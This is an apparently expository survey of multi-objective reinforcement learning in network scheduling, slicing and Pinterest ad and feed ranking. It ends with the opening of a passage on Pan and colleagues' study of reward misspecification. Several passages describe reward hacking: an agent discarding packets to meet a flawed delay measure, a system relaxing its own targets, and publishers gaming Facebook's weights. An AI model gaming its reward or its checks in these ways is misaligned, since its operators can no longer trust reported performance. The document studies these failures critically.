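Here r is the reward vector, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a* the action that looks best in s′ under w. An older copy of the network supplies Q, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Suppose r is (1, 0) and γ is 0.9. Under weights that favour throughput, the best next action has estimates of (5, 4), so the target is (5.5, 3.6). Under weights that favour responsiveness, the best next action has estimates of (2, 8), so the same stored step gives a target of (2.8, 7.2). One experience can therefore train the network for any weighting, provided the memory holds the separate scores.

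Abels and colleagues train the agent on each sampled step using two sets of weights, the current set and one picked at random from those used earlier. The current set teaches the agent the current priorities, while the earlier set keeps it from forgetting what it learned under previous ones.

An ordinary replay memory discards its oldest entries, so after a long spell of favouring throughput it holds little except experience from that spell, and an agent whose priorities then change has nothing useful to learn from. The researchers added a second memory to preserve variety. When a complete run leaves the ordinary memory, they compare its returns on all objectives with those of the runs already in the second memory, and keep it if it makes that collection more diverse. They keep or discard whole runs because a gap in the middle would break the chain of estimates from the outcome back to the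 start.

They tested the method on Minecart, a simulated game in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them and burns fuel. The weights are the prices, and each of seven policies is best at some prices. The prices jumped every 50,000 steps in one test and drifted to a new random target over ten episodes in the other. The table gives the average regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent earned.

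| Agent | Price jumps, ordinary memory | Price jumps, diverse memory | Price drift, ordinary memory | Price drift, diverse memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no weight input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Several networks, each for some weights | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Weight input, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Weight input, trained on past weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
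| Weight input, trained on both | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |

When prices jumped, the network that trained only on the current weights did worse than one with no weight input, because it forgot what it had learned about earlier prices. The diverse memory recovered most of the lost performance. Keeping several networks worked about as well as the full method by the end of that test, but it failed when prices drifted, because no network had time to learn before the weights changed again. Under drifting prices, the agent with no weight input settled on one policy and used it at every price.

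### A scheduler with a dial between throughput and fairness

In Minecart the agent learns while the weights change, but a network operator would usually want the learning finished before the agent handles live traffic. In *Multi-objective Scheduling in Wireless Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toure, Tsilimantos and colleagues therefore train the agent on many weightings and let the operator choose among them afterwards.

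Their simulated base station serves eight devices and lets one of them use the channel in each millisecond. The reward vector has three parts. The first is total throughput. The second is fairness, which they measure with Jain's index:

F = (x₁ + … + x₈)² / (8 × (x₁² + … + x₈²))

Each x is the amount of data one device has received so far. The index is 1 when all eight devices have received the same amount and 1/8 when one device has received everything. The third part is minus the number of packets dropped because a device's buffer is full. Throughput and fairness conflict when some devices have a better signal than others, since serving only the device with the best signal moves the most data.

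The weights are w for throughput, 1 − w for fairness and a constant 0.5 for drops, so the operator adjusts only w. The researchers first standardise the three rewards, using 75,000 samples from runs of simpler schedulers. During training, they draw a new w for each episode and train on every stored step with four more random values of w. To estimate the value of the next state, the network compares the policies it has learned for the other sampled values of w and uses whichever scores best under the current one.

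The baselines are established scheduling rules, each of which makes one fixed trade-off. MaxWeight serves the device with the largest product of queue length and data rate. Proportional fair serves the device with the highest ratio of current rate to past throughput, and EXPB extends this rule to account for queue length. The table shows averages over 100 simulated environments.

| Scheduler | Throughput (Mbps) | Fairness | Packets dropped |
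|---|---|---|---|
| MaxWeight | 14.40 | 0.90 | 13.7% |
| Single network, w = 1 | 14.45 | 0.92 | 14.0% |
| EXPB | 13.62 | 0.97 | 20.0% |
| Single network, w = 0 | 13.84 | 0.976 | 17.3% |

Toure and colleagues' agent outperforms EXPB on all objectives but, contrary to what they state, does not outperform MaxWeight on all of them. It is fairer than MaxWeight but drops slightly more packets, and its throughput gain of 0.05 Mbps is smaller than the variation between environments (a standard deviation of about 0.1). The agent is still useful because one trained network matches a good fixed rule at each end of the weight range.

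Moving w from 0 to 1 raises throughput by only 4%, and the constant weight on drops may be part of the reason. Each of the eight devices is sent 3,000 packets per second of 700 bits each. The total of 16.8 Mbps is more than the base station can send, so nearly every packet it fails to deliver must eventually overflow a buffer. The 14.45 Mbps delivered at w = 1 leaves 14% undelivered, exactly the reported drop rate, and the 13.84 Mbps delivered at w = 0 leaves 17.6%, close to the reported 17.3%. The drop penalty is therefore largely a second reward for throughput, and it still applies when the operator sets the throughput weight to zero. This may be useful, because Jain's index is also 1 when all eight devices receive equally little, so an agent rewarded only for fairness would have no reason to serve any device quickly.

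Sweeping w through 101 values on one saved environment showed a gradual trade-off between the extremes. Each preference stayed fixed for the whole run, so the results don't show what happens immediately after an operator changes it.

### Which weights to practise on

An agent that trains on random preferences needs a distribution to draw them from. *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* (Heo, Rim and Choi, 2025) shows how an even distribution, the obvious choice, can cause problems.

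Their agent manages the software that internet traffic passes through, such as firewalls and proxies. It can add or remove copies of each program on each server. More copies shorten delays but use more computing power, so the reward is

R = −(average delay relative to the agreed limit) − α × (number of copies)

The first weight stays at 1 and the operator changes α. For example, when a server fails, a higher α makes the agent use fewer resources, which keeps the remaining servers from overloading and failing too.

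To see how α affects behaviour, the researchers trained separate agents at six fixed values from 0 to 0.05 and counted the copies each one used. The count fell steeply at first and then levelled off. They fitted an exponential curve to it:

V = Vmax × e^(−λα)

The researchers wanted every level of V, the number of copies above the minimum, to appear equally often in training. By the change-of-variables rule, α must then follow an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λα). On the Internet2 network map, λ was 145.45.

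The fitted curve shows that a uniform distribution matches this goal poorly. V has halved by α = 0.0048, and nine tenths of its fall has happened by α = 0.0158. An agent that draws α uniformly between 0 and 0.05 therefore spends less than a tenth of its training on the first half of the fall and more than two thirds on the last tenth, where different weights lead to nearly the same behaviour.

Heo and colleagues then compared two agents, one trained on the exponential distribution and one on the uniform distribution, with specialists each trained for a single test value of α. The exponential agent matched or beat the specialists at every value. The uniform agent did poorly at small values, which were rare in its training. In a second task, which added a weight for electric power, the uniform agent scored below all the specialists. Each agent did best when the test preferences came from its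 own training distribution, but testing on the other distribution lowered the exponential agent's score only a little and the uniform agent's a lot.

The result shows only that a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.05 was a poor choice. A narrower range would have put more training where behaviour changes, but the researchers would still have needed a curve like theirs to choose it. To get that curve, they first had to train a set of fixed-weight agents, which is the work a weight-conditioned agent is supposed to save.

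During a staged server failure, the researchers raised α by hand, which required knowing what value to set, and lowered it again after the repair. The exponential agent cut its resource use and then returned to normal, while the fixed-weight agents behaved as before.

### From a request to a preference vector

In the Ericsson system of Demirel and colleagues, the operator no longer does that job. The system's controller handles link adaptation, the choice of how many bits to pack into each radio transmission. Packing in more bits carries more data when the signal is good but causes more errors when it is bad. The two parts of the reward vector are the bits successfully delivered per packet (weight ω) and the radio resources the packet used (weight 1 − ω).

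An operator would struggle to guess the best value of ω, the weight on delivered bits. When ω is near 0, the controller makes almost no errors but is slow. When ω is near 1, it overloads the channel and relies on retransmissions, so about 60% of blocks arrive with errors. Throughput peaks when ω is about 0.34, and raising the weight further reduces it. Spectral efficiency peaks at about 0.5.

The system therefore searches for the preference vector that will best meet the operator's request. Once a second, a program fits a statistical model to recent measurements, predicts the best vector and passes it to the controller. In a two-minute simulation, the request was to maximise throughput while guaranteeing 99.99% reliability for one class of traffic. The search settled near ω = 0 for that class and 0.45 for ordinary broadband. Reliability exceeded the target for 94% of the run, and deep fades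 in the signal caused losses during the rest.

The language model that translates the operator's requests got 98% of test requests completely right after fine-tuning, up from 11.3% before. A second language model can revise the goal when the network can't meet it. One request was for maximum cell throughput and at least 7 Mbps for streaming users "whenever possible". Some users had signals too weak for 7 Mbps, and the system was wasting capacity on them. After the second model relaxed their target, cell throughput rose by 4.79%. The words "whenever possible" arguably permitted this change. Still, a system that can lower its own targets will look better when judged by how often it meets them, so an operator should also measure its performance against the original 7 Mbps.

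### A rule that moves the weight

Contracts often state a limit, such as an average delay of at most 10 milliseconds, and give no weight at all. Engineers can turn the limit into a weight that adjusts itself, the Lagrange multiplier. For the delay limit, the reward becomes

reward = throughput − λ × (delay − 10)

After each round of measurements, a simple rule updates λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (cost − limit))

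The limit here applies to the measured delay. The multiplier rises while the delay is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a step of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, four updates might go as follows.

| Update | Average delay (ms) | Delay minus limit | Old multiplier plus change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 0 + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
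| 4 | 4 | −6 | 0.5 − 0.6 | 0 |

After the second update, each millisecond of delay lowers the agent's reward as much as losing 0.6 units of throughput would, so the agent gives up some throughput to reduce delay. By the fourth update, traffic has eased and the limit no longer constrains the agent. The formula would give a weight of −0.1, which would reward delay, so the rule sets the weight to zero.

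Slicing researchers have used this method for years. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) puts the multipliers into the agent's reward and alternates between improving the policy and updating the multipliers. *Atlas* (2022) uses the same kind of rule to configure slices to meet their service agreements, and *SliceFed* (2026) gives each base station three multipliers for its limits on interference and service quality. Some developers also use a rule to adjust the reward weights when training language models.

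The operator no longer has to guess a weight, but the limit holds only after the multiplier settles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022), the probability of breaking a service agreement reached 15% with multipliers alone. Adding a fallback cut it to about 1%. A module predicts whether the agent's next action will break the agreement and, if so, switches control to a cautious rule-based policy that uses more resources.

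The multiplier also rises slowly when violations are small. If delay is 10.1 milliseconds in the example above, the multiplier rises by only 0.01 per update and takes 40 updates to rise as much as it did in the first row of the table. *Learning of Uplink Resource Allocation with Multiuser QoS Constraints* (2025) describes this problem in a system that uses neural networks to set the multipliers, and uses a non-linear function to increase the penalty for minor violations.

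The multiplier can also fail to settle, because the reward at any moment is still a weighted sum. Suppose the three policies that scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and responsiveness must meet an average responsiveness of at least 4. While λ is below 1, the speed-first policy earns the highest reward but misses the requirement, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the response-first policy earns the highest reward and exceeds the requirement, so λ falls again. If the agent spends 60% of its time on the first and 40% on the second, it averages (6, 4). That meets the requirement and is faster than the compromise policy, but responsiveness is zero 60% of the time. An engineer who stops training at a random moment gets one extreme or the other. *Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks* (2024) warns more generally that stopping at an arbitrary point doesn't guarantee a policy that meets its requirements.

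Stopping training also freezes the multiplier, so it becomes a fixed weight again. In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) raise this objection to an earlier slicing system, which applied its constraints only during training and so could not respond to new conditions afterwards. To avoid this, *Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks* combines the multiplier with a weight-conditioned policy. The agent takes the multipliers as an input and trains on many sampled values. Once the agent is running, the update rule keeps adjusting the multipliers based on measured service quality, and the agent responds without retraining.

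### Limits enforced outside the reward

SafeSlice divides bandwidth among slices that include virtual-reality gaming, where late data can spoil the experience. It handles long-run and momentary latency differently, and it uses no multiplier that changes while it runs.

For the long run, it relies on the reward, a weighted sum of unused bandwidth and a latency score. The score uses the same S-shaped curve as the group's 2023 design, centred on each slice's acceptable latency. All the weights are fixed. With equal weights on the two parts, leaving another 10% of the bandwidth unused adds 0.05 to the reward. That offsets a 0.1 drop in the latency score, so the reward discourages high latency but doesn't rule it out.

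A safety layer between the agent and the network deals with momentary latency. The agent proposes a division of the bandwidth, and a separate model, trained on past measurements, predicts the average latency in each slice. If every prediction is within its limit, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise, the layer considers only the permitted divisions predicted to meet the limits and picks the one closest to the proposal, which preserves most of the agent's proposed saving in bandwidth.

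Compared with its baselines, SafeSlice reduced momentary latency violations by up to 93%, average latency by up to 83% and resource use by up to 22%. An operator can also change the limit without retraining the agent, because the layer compares its predictions with whatever limit is set. This may be more practical than adjustable reward weights for an operator whose contracts change.

The protection depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and a 93% reduction still leaves some violations. The limit applies to the average over a slice's users, so one player can get very poor service while the slice stays within the limit. Under heavy overload there may be no safe division, so the network needs another rule to decide who loses out.

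### Equal steps in the weights, unequal steps in behaviour

An operator who raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would like the controller's behavior to change about as much as it does from 0.8 to 0.9. Jin, Zhao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether this happens in *Preference-Agile Multi-Objective Optimization for Real-time Vehicle Dispatching*, although their controller directs trucks at a container port. The agent sends each free truck to one of 28 quay cranes, aiming to keep the cranes from standing idle and the trucks from driving empty. It combines these two goals with the Chebyshev rule instead of a weighted sum, so in principle it can also reach compromises that no weighted sum would select.

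The researchers compared their single weight-conditioned network with 11 agents they trained separately, one for each weighting. The table shows five of the weightings.

| Weight on crane idle time | Single network: idle minutes per crane | Single network: empty metres per task | Separate agents: idle minutes per crane | Separate agents: empty metres per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.04 | 799 | 12.16 | 877 |
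| 0.7 | 13.69 | 657 | 12.39 | 756 |
| 0.5 | 15.97 | 600 | 13.32 | 669 |
| 0.3 | 18.34 | 544 | 16.87 | 552 |
| 0.0 | 21.06 | 500 | 27.24 | 483 |

With the single network, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.7 adds 0.65 minutes of idle time per crane, while an equal reduction from 0.3 to 0 adds 2.72 minutes, about four times as much. The difference is far larger with separate agents, where the same two changes add 0.23 and 10.37 minutes, so sharing a network can't be the main cause of the unevenness. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of trucks, the spread of tasks and the layout of the yards make one goal harder to improve than the other.

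Sharing a network narrows the range of results. Idle time varies by about 8 minutes across the single network's weightings and by 15 across the separate agents. If an operator cares only about crane idle time, the single network achieves 13.04 minutes and the agent trained separately for that goal achieves 12.16.

The researchers calibrate the preference input so that the agent responds more evenly to changes in it. They plot the outcomes of the trained policies on a chart with one goal on each axis, and treat each preference vector as a direction from a reference point. If the outcome for a preference lies off its direction, they find the two policies on either side and interpolate between their preference weights. Suppose a policy with a crane weight of 0.4 lies at 40 degrees, one with a weight of 0.6 lies at 60 degrees, and the operator requests 45 degrees. The request is a quarter of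 the way between them, so the agent receives a weight of 0.45. The researchers repeat this until they have a set of well-aligned policies, which they then use as references for later requests.

Calibration raised the hypervolume, the area of outcomes that the policies dominate, by only 0.4% to 1.8%. With 51 preferences, a measure of how evenly the policies are spaced also improved by roughly a tenth. Neither figure measures how far an outcome still lies from the direction the operator asked for. The method also corrects the preference setting only for the conditions under which the researchers plotted the outcomes, so it might need to be recalibrated for a port with fewer trucks or a different yard layout.

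Agents can also perform worse under weightings they were not trained on. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on 11 weightings and tested it on those and 90 new ones. All 11 training weightings gave outcomes that no other outcome dominated, but only 29 of the new ones did. The new outcomes filled gaps between the old ones, so the agent had learned something general, but for 61 of the new weightings an operator would have been better off choosing a different one.

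A network may also respond little to the weights it receives. In one variant, the researchers added the preference to the list of observations. The agent then kept crane idle time low whatever the preference, and accepted little extra idle time in exchange for shorter empty trips. Their final design processes the preference separately and multiplies it into the network's internal features, which makes it more likely to affect the agent's choices. However, Heo and colleagues appended the weight to other features at a later stage of their network, and their agent responded to it well. Each design therefore has to be tested by changing the weights and observing the outcomes.

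### What the measurements could miss

All the weight-conditioned controllers above ran in simulation, under conditions their designers had modelled. Lu and colleagues point out that controllers on real networks must also handle late and aggregated measurements, changing numbers of users and cells, and other programs that compete for the same resources. Any of these could change how a weight affects outcomes.

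These researchers also did not set out to test whether an agent was gaming an indicator. Toure and colleagues judge their scheduler by throughput, fairness and drops, and Jin and colleagues judge theirs by idle time and empty distance, the same quantities that the agents are rewarded for. Heo and colleagues use average delay in their reward, but they also report the share of traffic paths that exceed the agreed limit, which would reveal an agent that improved the average by neglecting a few paths. This share rose as the agent saved resources, which is the expected trade-off.

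Demirel and colleagues measure throughput and errors separately from the reward, and their figures show that the reward and measured performance can diverge. With ω near 1, the agent follows the reward and delivers as many bits per packet as it can, while throughput falls. The count of delivered bits is accurate, but resources have almost no weight, so the problem is misweighting. The search corrects it by choosing ω from measured performance.

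Adjusting the weights by a search or a multiplier can't correct a faulty measurement. If the delay indicator leaves out discarded packets, for instance, the multiplier rises until the agent discards enough late packets to bring measured delay below the limit. The multiplier then falls towards zero, and the operator sees that measured delay is well below the limit and the penalty no longer seems needed.

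## An agent that sets the ranking weights at Pinterest

In the previous section, the agent controls the network, and an operator, a search or an update rule supplies the weights. Pinterest, an image-sharing service where users save pictures ("Pins") to boards, uses agents that only choose weights. Its engineers built one for advertisements and another for the main feed, and tested both on live traffic.

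### Ranking by weighted predictions

When a user opens a feed, a recommender collects candidate items and predicts several outcomes for each one, such as the chance that the user will click on or save it. It then shows the items with the highest weighted sums of these predictions. The sum is a ranking score and not yet a reward, because no agent learns from it.

Suppose two ads compete for one space. Ad A is expected to earn more money, and ad B is more likely to get a click. Each ad's score is its expected revenue plus a click weight times its chance of a click.

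| Ad | Expected revenue | Chance of a click | Score if a click is worth 10 cents | Score if a click is worth 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 cents | 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.6 cents | 5% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The order reverses when the click weight passes about 13 cents, although neither the ads nor the predictions have changed.

Employees have usually picked these weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes a mixture of user surveys, judgement and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the results. At Pinterest, a leadership team from several departments set the weights for ads. A change could take weeks or months to reach users. The weights were the same for everyone and stayed the same even after engineers retrained the prediction models.

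### The advertising agent

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, replaced the fixed weights with an agent that picks a new set for each ad request. Pinterest scores an ad as follows:

score = expected revenue + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Expected revenue is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of the action the advertiser pays for. Each p is the predicted probability of a user action, such as a click, a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, or a purchase. An ad scores zero if its expected revenue is below a reserve price b.

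The state contains the user's profile (including age, gender and metropolitan area), a history of clicks and purchases, and the context of the request, such as the hour and the country. It omits advertisers' remaining budgets and the number of active users, which also affect the best weights but are hard to measure in time.

Each action sets the ranking weights and the reserve price. Yang and colleagues allowed ten evenly spaced values for each setting and divided the settings into three groups of related settings that change together, such as the weights for clicks and long clicks. That leaves 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible actions.

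The reward is a second weighted sum:

r = expected revenue + α p(click) + β p(long click) + γ p(purchase or other conversion)

The researchers chose α, β and γ separately for each type of advertising campaign. The values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for campaigns aimed at clicks, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for campaigns aimed at conversions, and all zero for campaigns in which the advertiser pays for each showing (an "impression"). They apply min-max scaling to the probabilities within each batch of requests before adding them. All the terms are predictions, so the agent learns from what the ranking models predict users will do.

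To collect training data, the system uses random weights on at most 0.5% of requests. The agent then learns with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the policy directly without estimating the value of each action:

θ ← θ + η × average of [r × ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, η for the step size and π(a|s) for the probability of choosing weights a in state s. Each update makes the logged choices more likely, in proportion to their rewards. If two sets of weights appear equally often in the data and earn average rewards of 3 and 1, training pushes their probabilities towards 75% and 25%. In live use, the system always chooses the most probable set of weights. The discount factor is zero, so the agent ignores anything that happens after the current request.

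This design was the only one of six to pass the researchers' offline checks. A model failed if it gave nearly everybody the same weights, or if it favoured weights that had earned less than random choice. Changing only the learning method, to one that also estimates values, made the design fail.

### Which users the gains cover

Yang and colleagues compared the agent with the hand-tuned weights in an A/B test and reported results for two populations. All the figures are relative changes, so a 10% rise would raise a click rate from 1% to 1.1%.

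| Population | Revenue | Ad impressions | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | +0.27% | +0.02% (not significant) | +1.62% | +1.03% | +0.67% |
| Treated segment | −0.16% (not significant) | −0.08% (not significant) | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

The 9.71% rise in the click rate applies only to the treated segment, which the researchers do not define. Revenue rose across the platform but did not change measurably in the treated segment. Quoting the larger click figure alongside the revenue gain would therefore combine results from different populations. Even the platform-wide rise in clicks is large for Pinterest, which regards 0.5% as substantial.

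### Changing the reward

In further live tests, the researchers changed the reward and trained the agent again. The table shows the results in the treated segment.

| Reward | Campaigns measured | Revenue | Ad impressions | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | All | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | All | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
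| Revenue and clicks, same coefficients for every campaign type | All | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue and clicks, same coefficients for every campaign type | Impression | −1.43% | −2.41% | +15.87% | +15.24% | n/a |
| No click terms for impression campaigns, larger revenue term | Impression | +0.21% | +0.33% | +0.97% | −1.17% | n/a |
| Same tailored reward | Conversion | +1.20% | −2.16% | +10.11% | +6.05% | −1.09% |
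| Conversions as the only user-value term for conversion campaigns | Conversion | +0.17% | −0.35% | +8.28% | +5.14% | +0.28% |

When revenue was the only goal, conversions fell by 6.29%. This can happen even though expected revenue includes the probability of a conversion for some campaigns, because a high bid can make up for a low probability. Revenue rose by only 0.23%, which may be indistinguishable from zero, as a change of −0.16% was in the main test.

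Adding clicks to the reward with the same coefficients everywhere raised clicks by 11% but reduced revenue. Impression campaigns suffered most because their advertisers pay for impressions rather than clicks. Removing the click terms for those campaigns restored their revenue and impressions but eliminated nearly all of the gain in clicks. For conversion campaigns, rewarding conversions instead of clicks turned a fall in the conversion rate into a slight rise, but most of the revenue gain disappeared.

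The researchers report outcomes for each reward but not the weights each agent learned. Because the agent can affect outcomes only through the weights and the reserve price, the different results imply different choices. The researchers do show how the weights vary between users for the agent as a whole. People who often click on ads get a higher click weight, a lower conversion weight and a lower reserve price. The reserve price is higher for people who often buy, probably because advertisers bid more for them.

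### Pareto sweeping in the main feed

Changing the advertising agent's priorities requires retraining it. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this retraining in the agent for Pinterest's main feed, Homefeed.

The agent sets two weights, one for saves and one for related-Pin impressions, which count how often a user is shown a Pin in a related-Pin context. These two terms make up almost 90% of the ranking score. Before the agent, the weights were 91.6 for saves and 9.1 for related-Pin impressions. The agent picks each weight from seven values, between 10 and 200 for saves and between 1 and 30 for impressions, which gives 49 combinations.

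The system uses random combinations on up to 1.25% of requests and records whether each request led to at least one save and at least one related-Pin impression. Further saves or impressions do not increase the reward. The researchers capped the rewards to stop rare bursts of activity from dominating training, and they acknowledge that this discards information about highly engaging content.

A neural network then estimates both probabilities for any request and any combination of weights. The agent chooses the combination with the highest value of

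α × (chance of a related-Pin impression) + (1 − α) × (chance of a save)

A higher α favours impressions over saves, and staff can change it in a settings file without retraining anything.

The network accounts for only the current request, so its two estimates are the same for every α. It therefore does not need α as an input, unlike Abels and colleagues' weight-conditioned agent.

Pareto sweeping means trying many values of α and keeping the policies that no other policy in the set dominates. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values. They predicted each policy's performance from a week of random-weight requests that the network had not trained on, averaging the outcomes of the requests whose random combination matched the one the policy would have chosen. On average, one request in 49 matches. The remaining policies form an approximate Pareto front, from which the company's decision-makers pick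 one. Like any method based on a weighted sum, the sweep can miss some compromises.

### What the live tests found

The researchers tested three values of α for two weeks, each on 1% of Homefeed traffic. They also counted Successful Sessions, which are visits with at least one important positive action. This count is not part of the reward. The changes are relative to the old fixed weights.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related-Pin impressions, predicted | Related-Pin impressions, live | Successful Sessions, live |
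|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

Raising α moved the live results in the intended direction, with fewer saves and more related-Pin impressions. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live changes. But each correlation is based on only three data points, and a high correlation does not mean the predictions were accurate. At α = 0.24, impressions rose by about a quarter of the predicted amount.

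A second test used different values of α for different groups of users. With α at 0.07, casual users saved 7.62% more Pins, and their related-Pin impressions rose slightly. For the least active group, the predictions sometimes had the wrong sign. The balanced policy lowered this group's saves by 1.42% instead of raising them by the predicted 3.12%, even though the correlation for the group was 0.929.

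The results for the most frequent savers show roughly how much the test varies by chance. Only one value of α looked safe for this group, so all three versions of the test used it for them. Their saves still changed by −0.09%, +0.36% and −0.11%, so differences of half a percentage point between versions could be due to chance for this group.

To test whether the agent helped by personalising the weights or only by finding better average ones, the researchers gave everybody fixed weights equal to the agent's averages, which raised the impression weight from 9.1 to 11.83. Saves fell by 0.24% and Successful Sessions rose by 0.02%. With personalised weights, saves rose by 0.12% and Successful Sessions by 0.11%, small gains that favour personalisation.

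### The weights that people still choose

Yang and colleagues call manual tuning "unprincipled" because the team doing it often has no clear mathematical objective. A reward function supplies one, and an agent can fit the weights to each request, which no team could do by hand. However, the researchers still had to choose the coefficients in the reward, such as counting a click as 1.0 in one type of campaign and 0.1 in another. They did this much as a team sets ranking weights, by running live tests, seeing which measures fell and adjusting the coefficients.

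This move leaves fewer numbers to set, since the ad score has more than ten adjustable settings and the reward has three coefficients for each campaign type. The coefficients also relate more directly to business results. Their meaning still depends on scaling, though, because the gap between the least and most clickable ads in a batch counts as one unit, however small it is.

The Homefeed design makes the remaining choice easier to see, because decision-makers compare predicted outcomes before they set α. But they can choose only from the front they are shown, and the engineers had already decided to measure saves and related-Pin impressions on it and not to count a second save.

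Other companies also use automated agents to choose ranking settings. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) treats ranking weights at the social media company ShareChat as actions and trains a policy to maximise one overall "North Star" reward. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents at Google that propose ranking settings for the Discover feed, filter out weak proposals and run the live tests. The agents try to raise a set of primary measures without letting secondary ones fall below set limits. Their prompt lists the primary measures, which Google revises as its strategy changes. The formula for the objective adds these measures together, which amounts to choosing equal weights.

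### Outcomes outside the reward

The advertising agent trains on predicted revenue, clicks and conversions, while the A/B test counted real ones. The test is a useful check because an agent that had only found ads with overestimated click rates would not have raised the real click rate by 9.71%. The reward formula also has no separate term for ad impressions. Yang and colleagues report no figures on whether users liked the ads, advertisers got a better return or people kept using Pinterest for longer, and they list long-term effects as future work.

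For Homefeed, the main measure outside the reward is Successful Sessions, but it still measures engagement, and it overlaps with the reward if a save counts as one of the positive actions. Zhou and colleagues say that Pinterest monitors negative feedback during its tests, but they don't report any results for it. They, too, leave long-term effects to future work.

Neither group tested for reward hacking. Revenue or conversions fell under some of the advertising rewards, but these falls look like trade-offs, because those rewards gave little or no weight to the measure that fell.

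### How publishers responded to Facebook's weights

Facebook's 2018 feed also ranked posts by a weighted sum, but without reinforcement learning. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a model predicted how likely a user was to interact with each post, and employees set the weight of each kind of interaction. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the angry reaction was worth five likes in 2017, four after a cut in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and nothing from September 2020. After the last cut, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. Publishers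 and political parties had also responded to the weights. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the 2018 change. Some people also gamed the comment count with replies as short as a full stop, each worth 15 likes until Facebook stopped counting them.

An ordinary A/B test can easily miss this kind of response. A publisher has little reason to change its posts when a new policy affects only 1% of traffic, as in each version of the Homefeed test, and any change it does make reaches users in every version. Milli and colleagues point out that tests on publishers are difficult to run alongside tests on users. They also suggest that people may anticipate publishers' reactions better than automated methods do, which is a reason to keep employees involved in choosing the weights.

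## Simulated traffic, epidemic and insulin control with wrong rewards

Researchers in the studies of mobile networks and advertising judged their agents mainly by the quantities in the reward, so they could easily have missed reward hacking. A simulator allows a stricter test, in which researchers write down a true objective, train an agent on a reward that departs from it in a known way, and score the agent on both. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with nine wrong rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, when there were many reports of reward hacking but little systematic work on it.

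### Four simulators and three kinds of error

The traffic simulator mixes cars that the agent drives with cars that follow a standard model of human driving. In one road layout, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. In the other, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The agent receives the position and speed of its own cars and their nearest neighbours, and sets its own cars' acceleration.

The epidemic simulator models COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas, with five levels of restrictions. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current level. In the insulin simulator, the agent chooses a dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a noisy glucose monitor. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at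 enemies.

The researchers trained the traffic and epidemic agents with PPO, which was also used for the better network-slicing agents. For insulin they used soft actor-critic, which encourages the agent to vary its choices, and for Riverraid they used IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game at once. For each wrong reward they trained agents of different sizes, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They used size as a rough measure of capability because a larger network can represent more complicated policies.

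Pan and colleagues sort the errors in a reward into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic:

- **Wrong weights.** The reward contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions. If the weight on acceleration is too small, the reward underpenalises emissions.
- **Wrong indicator.** The reward captures a goal with a different measure. Congestion can mean long commutes or low average speed, and a designer may choose speed when the city cares about commutes. The researchers call this an ontological error.
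- **Narrow scope.** The reward measures only some places or times. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows all nine cases. The last two columns record what happened as the agents grew.

| Simulator | True objective | Error in the training reward | Kind | True score fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
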